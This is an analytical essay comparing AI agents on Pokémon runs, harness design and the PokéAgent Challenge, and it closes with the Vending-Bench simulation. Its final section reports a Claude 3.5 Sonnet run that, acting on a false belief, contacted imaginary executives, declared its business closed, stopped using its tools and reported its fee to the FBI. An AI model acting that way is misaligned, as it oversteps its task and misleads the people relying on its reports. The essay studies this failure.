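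Most other details come from an account by a friend of Bradshaw's who watched the run, and from viewers' comments on that account. The friend did not think Opus 4.7 was much more intelligent than the two models before it, and believed that a series of modest improvements had added up to a win. Opus 4.6 is the most useful comparison because it reached Victory Road quickly and then stayed there for months. An improvement that Opus 4.6 already had can't by itself explain why Opus 4.7 got out.

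### Seeing the switches

Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches in Victory Road, so unlike Opus 4.6, it didn't have to try every tile. A model that knows where a switch is can plan which side to push the boulder from and which corners to avoid.

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the earlier limit. The increase is very unlikely to have mattered here, since a Game Boy screen has only 160 by 144 pixels, or about 23,000. Earlier models could also take in the whole screen at full resolution, so Opus 4.7 must have become better at interpreting it. How much of the improvement was in vision depends on whether Opus 4.6 saw the odd tile, which viewers dispute. If it did but dismissed the tile as decoration, Opus 4.7 mainly improved at judging what the tile was for.

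Claude Opus 4.7's vision was still uneven. It saw trees but did not always realise when it could cut them down. In Silph Co. it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out where to use the Card Key. It gave up, did something else, and solved the problem only when it came back.

In one Victory Road puzzle, Claude's notes and stored screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but Claude took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Bradshaw's friend attributed this to weak spatial reasoning.

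### Changing tactics and reading the screen near the goal

Bradshaw's friend thought Opus 4.7 was quicker than Opus 4.5 to notice that something wasn't working and try something else, but slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6, which spent months in Victory Road. Changing tactics faster probably helped Opus 4.7 reach Victory Road, but it doesn't explain how the model got through.

An agent that knows it is stuck still needs a better idea. Hershey told viewers in 2025 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was well aware when it had spent 100 steps on a problem and found this "very frustrating". But Opus 4 won only three badges, the same number as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At Erika's Gym or in Victory Road, finding a better idea depended on recognising a particular tree or tile.

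Opus 4.7 was also less likely to see what it hoped to see when it thought it was close to its goal. Opus 4.5 had mistaken tables and a grey wall for an elevator. In a comparable situation, Opus 4.7 noticed a pocket at the bottom of the screen, kept following its notes and worked through the possibilities. It failed on its first attempt but was still much faster than Opus 4.5. Bradshaw's friend suspected that this improvement might just come from better vision, since a model that sees an object clearly has less need to guess. The run provides no way to tell whether that was the reason.

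### Notes and preparation

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 is better than earlier models at keeping important notes in files and using them later. This is consistent with one viewer's description of Victory Road, where Claude wrote down its solutions to the boulder puzzles and used these notes to solve each one again several times, although it didn't need to. Opus 4.6, by contrast, had deleted its description of a switch.

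Good notes can't explain how Claude solved each puzzle the first time, and the harness may account for some of the improvement. On the stream in 2025, Opus 4 had only one memory file, created by Hershey's software. Hershey later lifted the limits on memory files, so Opus 4.7 had more freedom to organise its notes than some of its predecessors.

A cleaner test would give the same model the same task with and without notes. Anthropic ran a similar test with two newer models in the card game Slay the Spire and reported that notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Nobody has published such a test of Opus 4.7 in Pokémon.

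The model also planned a little further ahead than Opus 4.5. It understood that trainers attack when they see the player, and it avoided them when they were on the screen. It needed a couple of attempts at the final battles. After narrowly losing to the rival, it bought healing items and items that revive fainted Pokémon, and it remembered to use one in the deciding fight.

### What changed in the harness

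Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools. The first enlarges a chosen part of the screen, which adds no information but often helps language models perceive detail. He probably added it because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had so much trouble in Victory Road. Opus 4.7 could see the switches there without the tool, but needed it to tell which way the arrows pointed in the Rocket Hideout.

The second tool stores screenshots, or parts of them, for later reference. It helped in Cerulean City, where Claude walked past the Pokémon Center it was looking for. Claude took the building for a shop because of its blue roof, although its sign began with "Poké". Every Claude model makes this mistake there at first, because in later games shops have blue roofs and Pokémon Centers have red ones. When Claude then reached a building marked "Mart", it was briefly confused, checked its stored picture and concluded that the earlier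 building was probably the Pokémon Center. The picture preserved the sign's wording, which Claude would have had no reason to write down because it thought it understood the sign. Bradshaw's friend thought the tool helped slightly but did not decide the run.

A less conspicuous change let Claude press the A button several times in one step during conversations and in menus. Victory Road is full of wild Pokémon, and running away from each one means clicking through several lines of text. Spending fewer steps on this left more of the context window for the puzzle, so a half-finished solution was less likely to be lost when the context was summarized. The viewer who pointed this out believed it mattered more than the zoom tool, but said the effect was hard to estimate.

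Other changes made the harness weaker. Since 2025, Hershey had removed the critic, the hints on reading the graphics and much of the general advice. Opus 4.7 therefore finished the game with less guidance than some earlier models had, which is the best argument for crediting the model.

Some readers were surprised that the harness had changed and asked how older models would do with the new one. Nobody knows, because a full run is too long and expensive to repeat. Hershey had also changed the harness for earlier models. Levine showed from the developer's own list that, for Opus 4.5, Hershey had extended the navigation tool to water and to the side entrances of gatehouses. Keeping the old prompts and harness would not have been neutral either. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models and advised users to adjust both. A cheaper experiment would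 start Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from the same saved game at the entrance to Victory Road and run each with the old and the new harness.

### Why the step counts are not comparable

Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses than its predecessors, so it could walk down several wrong corridors and still have a lower step count. The viewer who suspected that it had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 added that longer sequences might not have helped older models, because they could have made more mistakes with them.

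Two changes in Opus 4.7 also distort comparisons by tokens. Anthropic says that the model divides text into tokens differently, so the same input can count as up to 35% more of them, and that it thinks longer in the later stages of a task at high effort settings. The longer thinking also affects the number of hours.

Charts of the runs also make them hard to compare, because they usually show milestones in a fixed order, while the game leaves much of the order open. The same viewer plotted the raw data for Opus 4.7 and saw that, more often than in other runs, it entered a dungeon, did one or more other things and only then finished the dungeon. A chart that shows a steady climb hides these detours. The runs can still be compared by outcome, since Opus 4.7 finished the game and the earlier Claude models did not.

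### The discarded DIG

Luck also helped. When Claude received the item that teaches DIG, its team was already full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag. Claude therefore couldn't repeatedly dig out of caves, as earlier models had done. In Victory Road, leaving the cave would also have reset the boulders.

Viewers disagree about how much this mattered. One thought DIG would only have wasted time, because Claude could use its notes to solve the puzzles again. That is probably right for the puzzles it had solved and written down. But Opus 4.7 was quick to leave dungeons even without the move, so it would probably have used DIG often, and each time it left early it would have lost whatever it had not yet recorded. A second run in which Claude learned DIG might have taken much longer.

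### Leaving too early

Claude's readiness to try something else also led to an unnecessary detour. When it had some difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to fetch FLASH, a move that lights up the cave for human players. Claude didn't need it, because the harness marked the passable tiles even in the dark. It was doing no worse in the tunnel than earlier models had, and the viewer who described this episode thought it should have carried on.

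Claude did the same with dungeons that it could have solved one at a time. It left each one when it ran into difficulty and went off to do something else, so it had to travel between them repeatedly. The agent can also lose what it has worked out when it leaves, because a later summary may drop anything it has not written down.

*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* had drawn the opposite lesson from the previous year's model, that persistence helps a great deal. Both lessons fit the evidence because the better choice depends on the obstacle. Leaving helps if the agent lacks something it can find elsewhere, or if it holds a false belief that will fade while it is away. Opus 4.5 found the tree at Erika's Gym after a long absence, and Opus 4.7 recognised the door in Silph Co. after one too. Leaving does not help with a puzzle like Rock Tunnel, where everything the player needs is already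 there.

An agent in the middle of a puzzle can't easily tell which kind it is facing. Bradshaw's friend suspected that realising one is stuck is harder than it seems, and half-jokingly compared it to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever finish, which no general method can solve. The comparison is loose, because a player doesn't need certainty. Claude would benefit from noting how long it had been trying and what it had ruled out, and from leaving only when it had nothing new to test.

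### Had Anthropic trained Claude on the game?

One reader asked whether Opus 4.7 had won through general ability or because Anthropic had trained it on Pokémon, as companies train models for other well-known tests. The publicity around the stream gave Anthropic a motive. Another reader replied that Anthropic would have done this earlier if it were going to, and that the new model had improved in the same ways as previous ones.

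The stream's history supports the second reader. When Opus 4 came out in 2025, Anthropic praised the navigation guide it had written while playing, and one commenter assumed that the company had tuned the model on the game. That was unlikely, since the model earned only three badges. The timing of the 2026 win wasn't surprising either. A viewer who followed the forecasting site Metaculus reported that since February its users had mostly expected a victory in May or June. A model with much direct practice would also be unlikely to need nearly a day to push a boulder left. These are reasons to doubt heavy training on the game, but outsiders can't inspect the data to rule out a little.

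Claude has certainly learned about Pokémon Red from ordinary text. The later models referred to the rough location of dungeon exits, where the player gets important moves, and the order of the story. But they showed little or no knowledge of how to solve individual puzzles, where they spent most of their time.

### Claude Fable 5 and Pokémon FireRed

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's vision-only run of FireRed in June 2026, it did not say how long the run took. Bradshaw puts it at just over 50 hours. That is about an hour less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed with a much more elaborate harness, and less than a sixth of Opus 4.7's time in Red. The comparison with Opus 4.7 is rough because the game and harness both differed.

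Viewers watched every hour of Opus 4.7's run, so they know about the conveyor belt and the trip for FLASH. For Fable 5 there were only two short, edited videos, one of which soon disappeared, so nobody outside Anthropic can say where the model got stuck or for how long. The blogger Qingze Hu, whose partial replication reached the first badge, pointed out in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Anthropic also had not published the code, the cost or the number of attempts. He reasoned that the model must at least have had summaries and notes, because a whole game doesn't fit into any context window.

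As a rough check on the 50 hours, Hu's own run took 6 hours and 45 minutes for 2,000 steps. At that pace, 50 hours would allow about 15,000 steps, but Hu expected a complete game to take tens of thousands. Anthropic's run therefore either was faster per step or needed fewer steps than his figures would predict. The difference is not suspicious in itself, because Hu had only the first badge to extrapolate from.

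The question of training is harder to settle for Fable 5. Bradshaw wrote that there was, for the first time, some reason to suspect that a Claude model's training data included earlier runs, but too little information to be confident. Hu could not tell whether Fable 5's strong knowledge of FireRed came from the many online guides or from deliberate training. He noticed that an unrelated Alibaba model playing Pokémon Crystal misidentified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory, which suggests that ordinary text about the first games gets into every model's training data.

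A later experiment also points towards guides. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reported that the model knew Sapphire's region as thoroughly as FireRed's and played Sapphire faster. Anthropic had not showcased Sapphire, so special training on FireRed would not explain this, although training on many Pokémon games would. Deliberate training is feasible. *Training VLMs to use vision-only inputs to play games* (Karten, 2026) reported that Karten's team had trained a small vision model to play games from visual input alone before Fable 5's win, which he called a scaled-up version of that work. He offered no evidence about how Anthropic had trained its model.

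In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted with 80% confidence that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training and with no more help than the Claude stream gave. In August the blog counted the prediction as fulfilled. Opus 4.7's win is weak support for this, since it took more than twelve times the 26 hours that Bradshaw gives for an average human playthrough. Fable 5's 50 hours are much closer to his figure of about 30 for FireRed. The blog added that Claude might be the more efficient learner, because a child's brain does far more computation than the model. But a child playing for the first time has to discover the errands and the route, many of which Fable 5 already knew.

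## How much of the result is the harness: GPT runs, a shared benchmark and a coached model

OpenAI's models finished Pokémon Red about nine months before any Claude model did. On Jonathan Verron's stream, GPT Plays Pokémon, o3 won the game in 18,184 steps, and in August 2025 the newer GPT-5 won it in 6,470, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed about 106,500 steps for the almost identical Pokémon Blue. GPT-5 was probably the better player, but not sixteen times better, since the two models had different harnesses and the two streams defined a step differently.

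### The GPT Plays Pokémon stream

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares the stream harnesses as of around mid-2025. Verron's harness gave the model a screenshot, its location, the team's status, the player's money and the tile colours. The model pressed the buttons itself and had a notepad, a list of goals and a minimap that grew during play. The comparison lists a pathfinder for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT, so GPT-5's low total is hard to attribute to having more aids.

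The way Verron's stream counted steps may explain more of the result. The 6,470 steps were cycles of the model, though TechRadar took them to be the character's footsteps. On the same stream, GPT-5.1's 9,454 steps in Pokémon Crystal averaged 41 seconds each, while the character crosses a tile in a fraction of a second. In 41 seconds the model can reason at length and then send many button presses at once. Karten and his co-authors complain that the streams report "steps", "actions" and "turns" without a shared definition.

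Comparing o3 with GPT-5 avoids some of this, since the same developer ran both on the same game, though he may have changed the harness between runs. TweakTown attributed the improvement to fewer hallucinations, better spatial skills and better planning. The point about hallucinations is consistent with o3's trouble on the anonymous developer's harness, where its own false statements delayed it for hundreds of steps.

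GPT models still got stuck. In *Livestream*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the o3 stream, a viewer reported watching the character move six steps left and right for five minutes and guessed that this had used several hundred thousand tokens. Karten and colleagues describe a more serious problem in GPT models, "excessive plan commitment", in which a model follows a poor plan for hours or days. The fastest runs can't have contained much of this, because GPT-5.1's Crystal run lasted four and a half days, and one day on a bad plan would have used more than a fifth of its steps.

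Gemini 3 Pro took about 424 hours to finish Crystal on Zhang's stream, almost four times as long as GPT-5.1. When a reader asked why, the first answer was that nobody had played a full game with all the models on one harness. The code for a FireRed agent that uses OpenAI's models is public, according to MeshKore's *gpt-play-pokemon-firered* (2026), an entry in a software directory. Outsiders could in principle adapt it to another company's model, but they would have to pay for hundreds of hours of play.

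OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished FireRed on the GPT stream by July 2026 with a vision-only harness. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had finished the same game with a much more elaborate harness. Because the developer had taken help away, the later win is better evidence of a better model than a lower step count would be.

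### Pokémon Emerald against the clock

Seth Karten of Princeton and Jake Grigsby of the University of Texas at Austin organised the PokéAgent Challenge to make such comparisons possible. It began as a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in the second half of 2025. In one track, programs battled each other. In the other, the speedrunning track, an agent played Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, from the player's home town to a victory over Roxanne, the first gym leader. The organisers divided this stretch into 15 milestones so that agents that didn't finish still received a score for how far they got.

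The streams freeze the game while the model thinks, so it has unlimited time for each decision. In the speedrunning track the game keeps running, so slow reasoning lengthens the run. The agent receives the picture and some facts about its team, such as species, levels and health. It does not receive the state of puzzles, the position of moving obstacles, the items or the moves its Pokémon know. Agents that reach all 15 milestones are ranked by time, with ties broken by the number of actions. Each time the agent sends button presses counts as one action, much like a step on the streams.

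The best human speedrunner in the study reached the end in 18 minutes. Average players took 1 hour and 22 minutes.

To separate the effects of the harness from those of the model, Karten and colleagues describe every system by five features: what it shows the model about the game, which tools it offers, how it stores memories, how it gives feedback, and whether the model was trained specially for the task. They then ran several models in one harness and also tried models in several harnesses. When only the model changes, the harness can't be the cause of a difference in results.

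Their own harness has a coordinating model that plans the route and calls on helpers for battles, gym puzzles and other jobs. A pathfinder written in ordinary code works out routes. Two helpers address failures familiar from the streams. One compares the agent's beliefs with map data and a store of earlier discoveries when the agent is stuck. The other checks whether a goal is complete before the agent moves on to the next. The first helper can use map data that the main model's mistakes can't alter, a source that Claude's critic at Mt. Moon apparently lacked.

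When Karten's team let the agent search Pokémon wikis, the agent sometimes played worse because it found contradictory statements or applied advice meant for another version of the game. The team left web access out of the baseline runs. Gemini's search for the TEA came from a similar mix-up between game versions in its training data.

### One harness with several models, and one model with several harnesses

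Five models played on this harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours and 24 minutes, or about 1.8 times as long as an average human player. GPT-5.2 was slower, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slower still and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash took more actions than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, so the ranking depends on whether it is based on time or actions.

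Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every time, but with the same harness and game its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, more than a threefold difference. Viewers of the streams usually saw one run per model, and some of the improvements they noticed between one model and the next were smaller than that difference.

Changing the harness had a greater effect. Without one, the models completed effectively none of the task. They wandered aimlessly, repeated failed actions or got caught in dialogue loops. Karten and colleagues also tried commercial coding harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with tools for reading the game state, pressing buttons and finding routes. These did better than a bare model but lost track over thousands of decisions, in particular by making false assumptions about how far they had got in the game. The same underlying models finished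 this stretch of Emerald with the specialised harness, so finishing depended largely on the harness, while the choice of model determined how long it took.

The battling track is a simpler test. Its harness turns the state of the battle into text and looks a few turns ahead. Models are scored on their estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model from Google, scored 29% without the harness and 53% with it. Gemini 3 Flash, a strong model, scored 71% without it, so the harness closed more than half of the gap between the two. But a battle lasts only about 20 to 100 turns, so these scores are little help in understanding how agents get lost for days.

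The result for bare models is already dated. It agreed with an earlier benchmark, VideoGameBench, where the best models completed 0.48% of the games and no more than 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Then Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished FireRed from pictures within a few months of the March 2026 paper. These wins don't quite contradict the result, because the GPT stream pauses the game and a vision-only harness still has to preserve some memory of a run that long. But they weaken the claim by Karten and colleagues that a model needs a full set of modules for perception, memory, planning and action to make any progress.

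They also understate what the streams already had. They describe the stream systems as simple loops of observing and acting, with no explicit way for the model to evaluate its own decisions, and present their own system's self-reflection as the main difference. But the Claude and Gemini streams both had a critic in the spring of 2025, before the competition opened in July.

The competition's greatest limitation as evidence about stuck states is that it is short. It ends at Roxanne, the first of eight gym leaders, and the worst cases on the streams came much later in the game. An agent that finishes the PokéAgent route in two hours could still get stuck for a month in a building like the Cinnabar Mansion.

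### What the winning teams built

Of the 22 teams with valid entries in the speedrunning track, six reached all 15 milestones. The winner, Junik Bae's team Heatz, finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, faster than an average human player. The team's language model did most of its work before the run.

Bae first had a language model divide the route into small goals and write a short test for each one to check whether the agent had reached it. The model then wrote a script for each goal and ran it. When a script failed, the model read a summary of what had happened and rewrote either the script or the goal. Once all the scripts worked, Bae trained small neural networks to imitate them, then made the networks faster with further training by trial and error. The networks found shorter routes and skipped unnecessary battles, neither of which was in the scripts.

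In this method the language model writes and repairs its own harness. It can still get stuck, but this happens during preparation, when a test detects the failure and the model can try again. Similarly, Zhang let Gemini write its own tools in later runs of its stream, although it had to do so during the game.

The second-placed team, Hamburg PokéRunners, finished in 1 hour and 14 minutes. Its agent made decisions with a neural network trained entirely by trial and error, with rewards for progress, rather than with a language model. The network's memory included a list of 38 milestones and places, each marked as reached or not. Every penalty the team tried, such as a small deduction for each step, made the network play so cautiously that it stopped advancing. Apparently an agent can also get stuck because doing little is the safest way to avoid a penalty.

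The fastest team to rely on a language model during play, Anthonys, took about 1 hour and 29 minutes. Its harness recorded the character's recent positions and treated standing still for several turns as a sign of trouble. Team Deepest came fifth in 2 hours and 4 minutes but used the fewest actions, 649 compared with 1,608 for Heatz. It ran the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook containing instructions for each milestone and pictures of the buildings it had to find. The guidebook was a sensible choice for a race to the first gym, but it is partly responsible for the low action count.

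### Different models, different ways of getting stuck

Karten and colleagues describe a typical failure for each family of models. Claude models suffered "memory corruption cascades", in which false information entered the context and misled them for a long time. Gemini models switched back and forth between contradictory goals. GPT models stuck to their plans. Alibaba's Qwen models kept rechecking simple facts, such as whether water beats fire, until they ran out of time to move. In battles, weaker models also followed small mistakes with worse ones and lost games they could have won.

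The descriptions resemble behaviour seen on the streams, especially during Claude's time at Mt. Moon. But the paper gives no counts, and other evidence makes the distinctions less clear. Gemini's search for the TEA was also a case of corrupted memory, and Claude was the quickest to reject its own earlier claims in the anonymous developer's test.

The harness may account for some of these family traits. A false note can mislead a model for days only if the harness stores it and shows it again, and a model can alternate between goals only if it has several. Qwen's endless checking became fatal because the battle had a time limit. It would take many runs on one harness to show which habits belong to the models themselves, and the paper reports speedrunning results for only five models.

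### Jev picks from a list

Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, finished Pokémon Red in September 2026, although it could not see the screen or write a sentence. It receives a list of options with some facts about them, picks one and reports how confident it is. Andrew Boyd, whose company sells a platform for building AI agents, announced his attempt to finish the game with Jev on 17 September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*. On 23 September Jev beat the final trainers and entered the Hall of Fame, where the game records its winners.

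Jev could not have beaten Pokémon Red without help. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reported that Boyd's project page listed 474 changes to the harness, most of them shown with the failure in the game log that prompted them. If all of these fell between the announcement and the victory, the harness changed about 80 times a day. Jev crossed one ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. It also walked 53 times into the closed entrance to the room of Lorelei, the first of the four trainers before the Champion, who is the final opponent. After beating all four, Jev lost to the Champion's Alakazam and had to beat them again before it won later that day.

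The ladder is a clear example of a stuck state. Each crossing was probably a reasonable choice from the list Jev had, and Jev would keep crossing as long as the list on each side made the ladder look best. Claude 3.7 had done something similar at Mt. Moon over many hours, but it could at least have discovered the pattern in its notes and summaries. In Boyd's project, Claude Opus 5 was responsible for finding the pattern. It read the game log and changed the options, their wording and the data that came with them.

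Opus 5 was therefore a kind of critic, but a more powerful one than those on the streams. Zhang's critic could only give advice, which Gemini might ignore or misunderstand, whereas Opus 5 could remove a useless option from the list so that Jev could no longer choose it. Opus 5 also cut the text sent to Jev by about two thirds and replaced numbers with words, following TypeSafe's notes on the model. Useful tips that viewers sent through the chat were also added to the options.

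Another change made the harness ask for a decision every six seconds, instead of about once a second, when Jev was going round in circles. Jev would then have repeated itself more slowly and at lower cost, but it still needed a different list to get out.

Christian Mathiesen of the company Frigade ran a second Jev project. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town. The later version reads the game's memory, works out which actions are legal and lets Jev choose among them. Giving Jev meaningful options instead of buttons made the difference, and that change was entirely outside the model. On Mathiesen's page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Professor Oak admits that Jev only knew where to go next because it had a guide. The line advertises Frigade, which sells guides of this kind for software, but it describes the run accurately. Mathiesen estimated the cost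 at between $1 and $1.70 for 24 hours, far less than a large language model would cost.

A poker test bears on how much Jev contributed, because it gives some reason to doubt that Jev reasons much about the facts it receives. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, the blogger backnotprop (2026) gave Jev a straight and showed it the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush, the stronger hand. Jev still judged itself ahead and bet everything, five times out of five. This was one situation, and playing Pokémon requires different judgments, but it suggests that Jev needs the wording to make the right option look right, even when the facts already support it.

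A direct test would be to freeze Boyd's final harness, with all 474 changes, and play the game again from the start. A second run could replace Jev with a program that picks at random from the same options. If that program also finished the game, the list of options would have contained most of the solution. Pressing buttons at random is hopeless, but choosing at random among a few sensible actions might work well.

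Tom's Hardware contrasted Jev's win with chatbots that had stalled for months, and pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had still not finished Red in January. By September that comparison was out of date, since Opus 4.7 had finished the game in May. Jev's win relied on a cheap model coached by an expensive one, which would be practical wherever someone can afford to have a stronger model write the options once and then use the cheap one many times.

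### Testing the engineer or testing the model

Many people who watched these runs objected that a heavily assisted game mostly tests the person who built the assistance. Jev is the extreme case. The more decisions a harness makes in advance, the fewer remain to distinguish a good model from a bad one. The anonymous developer wrote in *Research Notes* that a harness covers up what the model lacks, such as long-term context and executive function (the ability to manage its own plans). Those abilities would also keep an agent from circling a building for days, so a harness that supplies them can hide the weakness people want to measure.

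ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems, therefore uses a plain harness without special tools for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games and has to work out the rules. ARC Prize argues that this makes a model's weaknesses more visible and comparisons fairer.

OpenAI replied in July 2026 with an experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game anew each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages without summarising them. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and replaced old history with summaries, as its products do. The score rose to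 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

In OpenAI's view, the official score had measured the model without parts that it always has in ordinary use. Discarding the model's reasoning is a design decision, and it may penalise some models more than others. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it sells the interface it recommends and its own model benefited. But the size of the change is hard to dismiss, and the mechanism is plausible, since a person who forgot every thought after each move would also struggle to solve a maze.

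Keeping more of the past helps a model that can use it to correct itself, but hurts one that just copies it, as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did in 2025. So no memory setting is neutral across models, and a "plain" harness can favour one by accident.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of help. A summary of old events, a notes folder or a tool for running code would help an agent with almost any long job, and leaving them out makes the test less realistic. A guidebook to the first gym or an option list that omits the closed door helps with only one game. A harness part is easier to defend if the developer built it before seeing the model fail at the point where it helps, and if it also works in a game the developer hasn't tried.

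When a model writes part of the harness, that model should get the credit for it. Gemini wrote its own route-finding scripts, so they count in its favour. The options that Opus 5 wrote for Jev are evidence about Opus 5, and they suggest that models are better at diagnosing another model's loop than at avoiding their own. However, Opus 5 had the advantage of reading the log without having made the decisions in it.

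Anthropic's Hershey has a different reason for running the game. In Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*, he said that it gives the company a quantitative way to see how a model is doing. Graham Neubig, a language technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, added that most tests consist of separate questions, while Pokémon shows a model's decisions towards one goal over a long time, which is closer to the work people now give to AI. Both are good reasons to watch a model play, even if the resulting number is hard to interpret.

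## Vending-Bench: simulated businesses that spiral

Running a vending machine is in some ways a simpler test than playing Pokémon, because the agent works entirely in text and has no pictures to misread or mazes to get lost in. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates such a business. The agent orders snacks, has them put in the machine, sets prices and collects the money. Backlund and Petersson, whose company Andon Labs tests AI agents, chose easy tasks to find out whether a model can keep doing them sensibly for a long time, an ability they call long-term coherence. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that models weren't yet digital co-workers because they lacked it.

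Some of the simulated businesses made good profits. In others, the agent abandoned its task for escalating, irrelevant behaviour, which Backlund and Petersson call a meltdown, and rarely recovered. One agent reported its $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It uses a search engine to find out what sells and to look up wholesalers near its address, then emails them. The wholesalers are real companies, but their replies are simulated. Overnight, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a reply from each wholesaler whose email address exists, using information about the company from the web. An order has to state the products and quantities, the delivery address and an account number.

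The supplier then confirms the order and gives an expected delivery date. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets another email once they are in its storage. Most of the breakdowns began when an agent treated the expected date as proof that the goods had arrived.

The main agent operates the machine only through a sub-agent, a second model instance that stands in for a human worker. The main agent gives the sub-agent written instructions and can ask it questions about what it has done. The sub-agent can move goods from storage to the machine, collect cash, set prices and report what the machine contains.

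A formula determines what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o estimates a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. If the elasticity is −2, for example, a price 10% above normal cuts sales by about 20%. The formula then adjusts for the weekday, month and weather, increases sales for a good variety of products, and adds random variation. An agent can learn some of these patterns. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that it sold more at weekends.

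Each tool use advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning. Each morning, the agent learns what it has sold and whether it has new email.

The harness shows the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Unlike the Pokémon streams, it doesn't summarize the older part, so the agent has to save anything it will need later. The agent can save to a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database it can search by meaning, none of which has a size limit.

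A run lasts at most 2,000 messages, counting both the model's replies and the messages it receives. It ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes its cash, the cash still in the machine and any unsold goods at their wholesale price.

### Results and the human baseline

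Backlund and Petersson tested nine models and planned five runs for each. The table shows seven of them and the human baseline.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
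| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |

Runs of the same model differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its net worth in three of five runs, and o3-mini in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the table leaves out, had one good run and four that failed within days without a sale. On average, every model's sales eventually stopped, and the models used their tools less as a run went on, most noticeably after about 120 simulated days.

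Even the successful runs were less impressive as businesses than their net worth suggests. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one, a Sonnet run, ended with more cash than its starting $500. The Sonnet run with the highest net worth was a different one, in which Claude piled up stock because it ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of first using what it had in storage.

The worst-run figures are misleading too. Sonnet's $476 almost certainly comes from the run that ended with the FBI, in which Claude sold nothing. The loss was small because simulated time stops when an agent refuses to use its tools, so it no longer pays the fee. That run therefore scored better than GPT-4o's worst run, even though every GPT-4o run sold at least 108 items.

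The human baseline is one person who played the agent's part through a chat interface for five hours, with no prior knowledge of the task. This person reached day 67 and was still selling at the end. One run can't show how much human results vary, and the person's view that they would be very unlikely ever to go bankrupt is only their own estimate. The comparison of net worth is also uneven, since the models often had more simulated days to earn money, with one o3-mini run lasting 222 days.

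### How Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to write to the FBI

The shortest Sonnet run lasted 1,076 messages and about 18 simulated days. The trouble began when Claude assumed its order had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. The goods weren't there yet, so the sub-agent reported errors.

Claude had also misread a rule, thinking the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days without paying the fee. It had more than $470 in its account, enough to pay the fee for about 230 more days, but it acted as if the business had only hours left.

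By message 190, Claude was searching the web for emergency contacts, including a chief executive. Three messages later, it wrote to an "Executive Team" about a system failure that threatened to bring down the business. The simulation contained no executives and no support team. At message 245, less than 24 hours before the failure it expected, Claude announced by email that it was closing the business.

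The simulation has no action for closing a business, so the email changed nothing, and the simulation charged the next $2. Claude still believed that the business had closed, so it concluded that the charges were unauthorised. At message 311 it complained to "all departments" about fees charged after the business was terminated. At message 359 it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report the automated theft of funds through a compromised vending machine.

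Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned in a similar way at Mt. Moon. In both cases the model saw evidence against its false belief but interpreted it in a way that preserved the belief.

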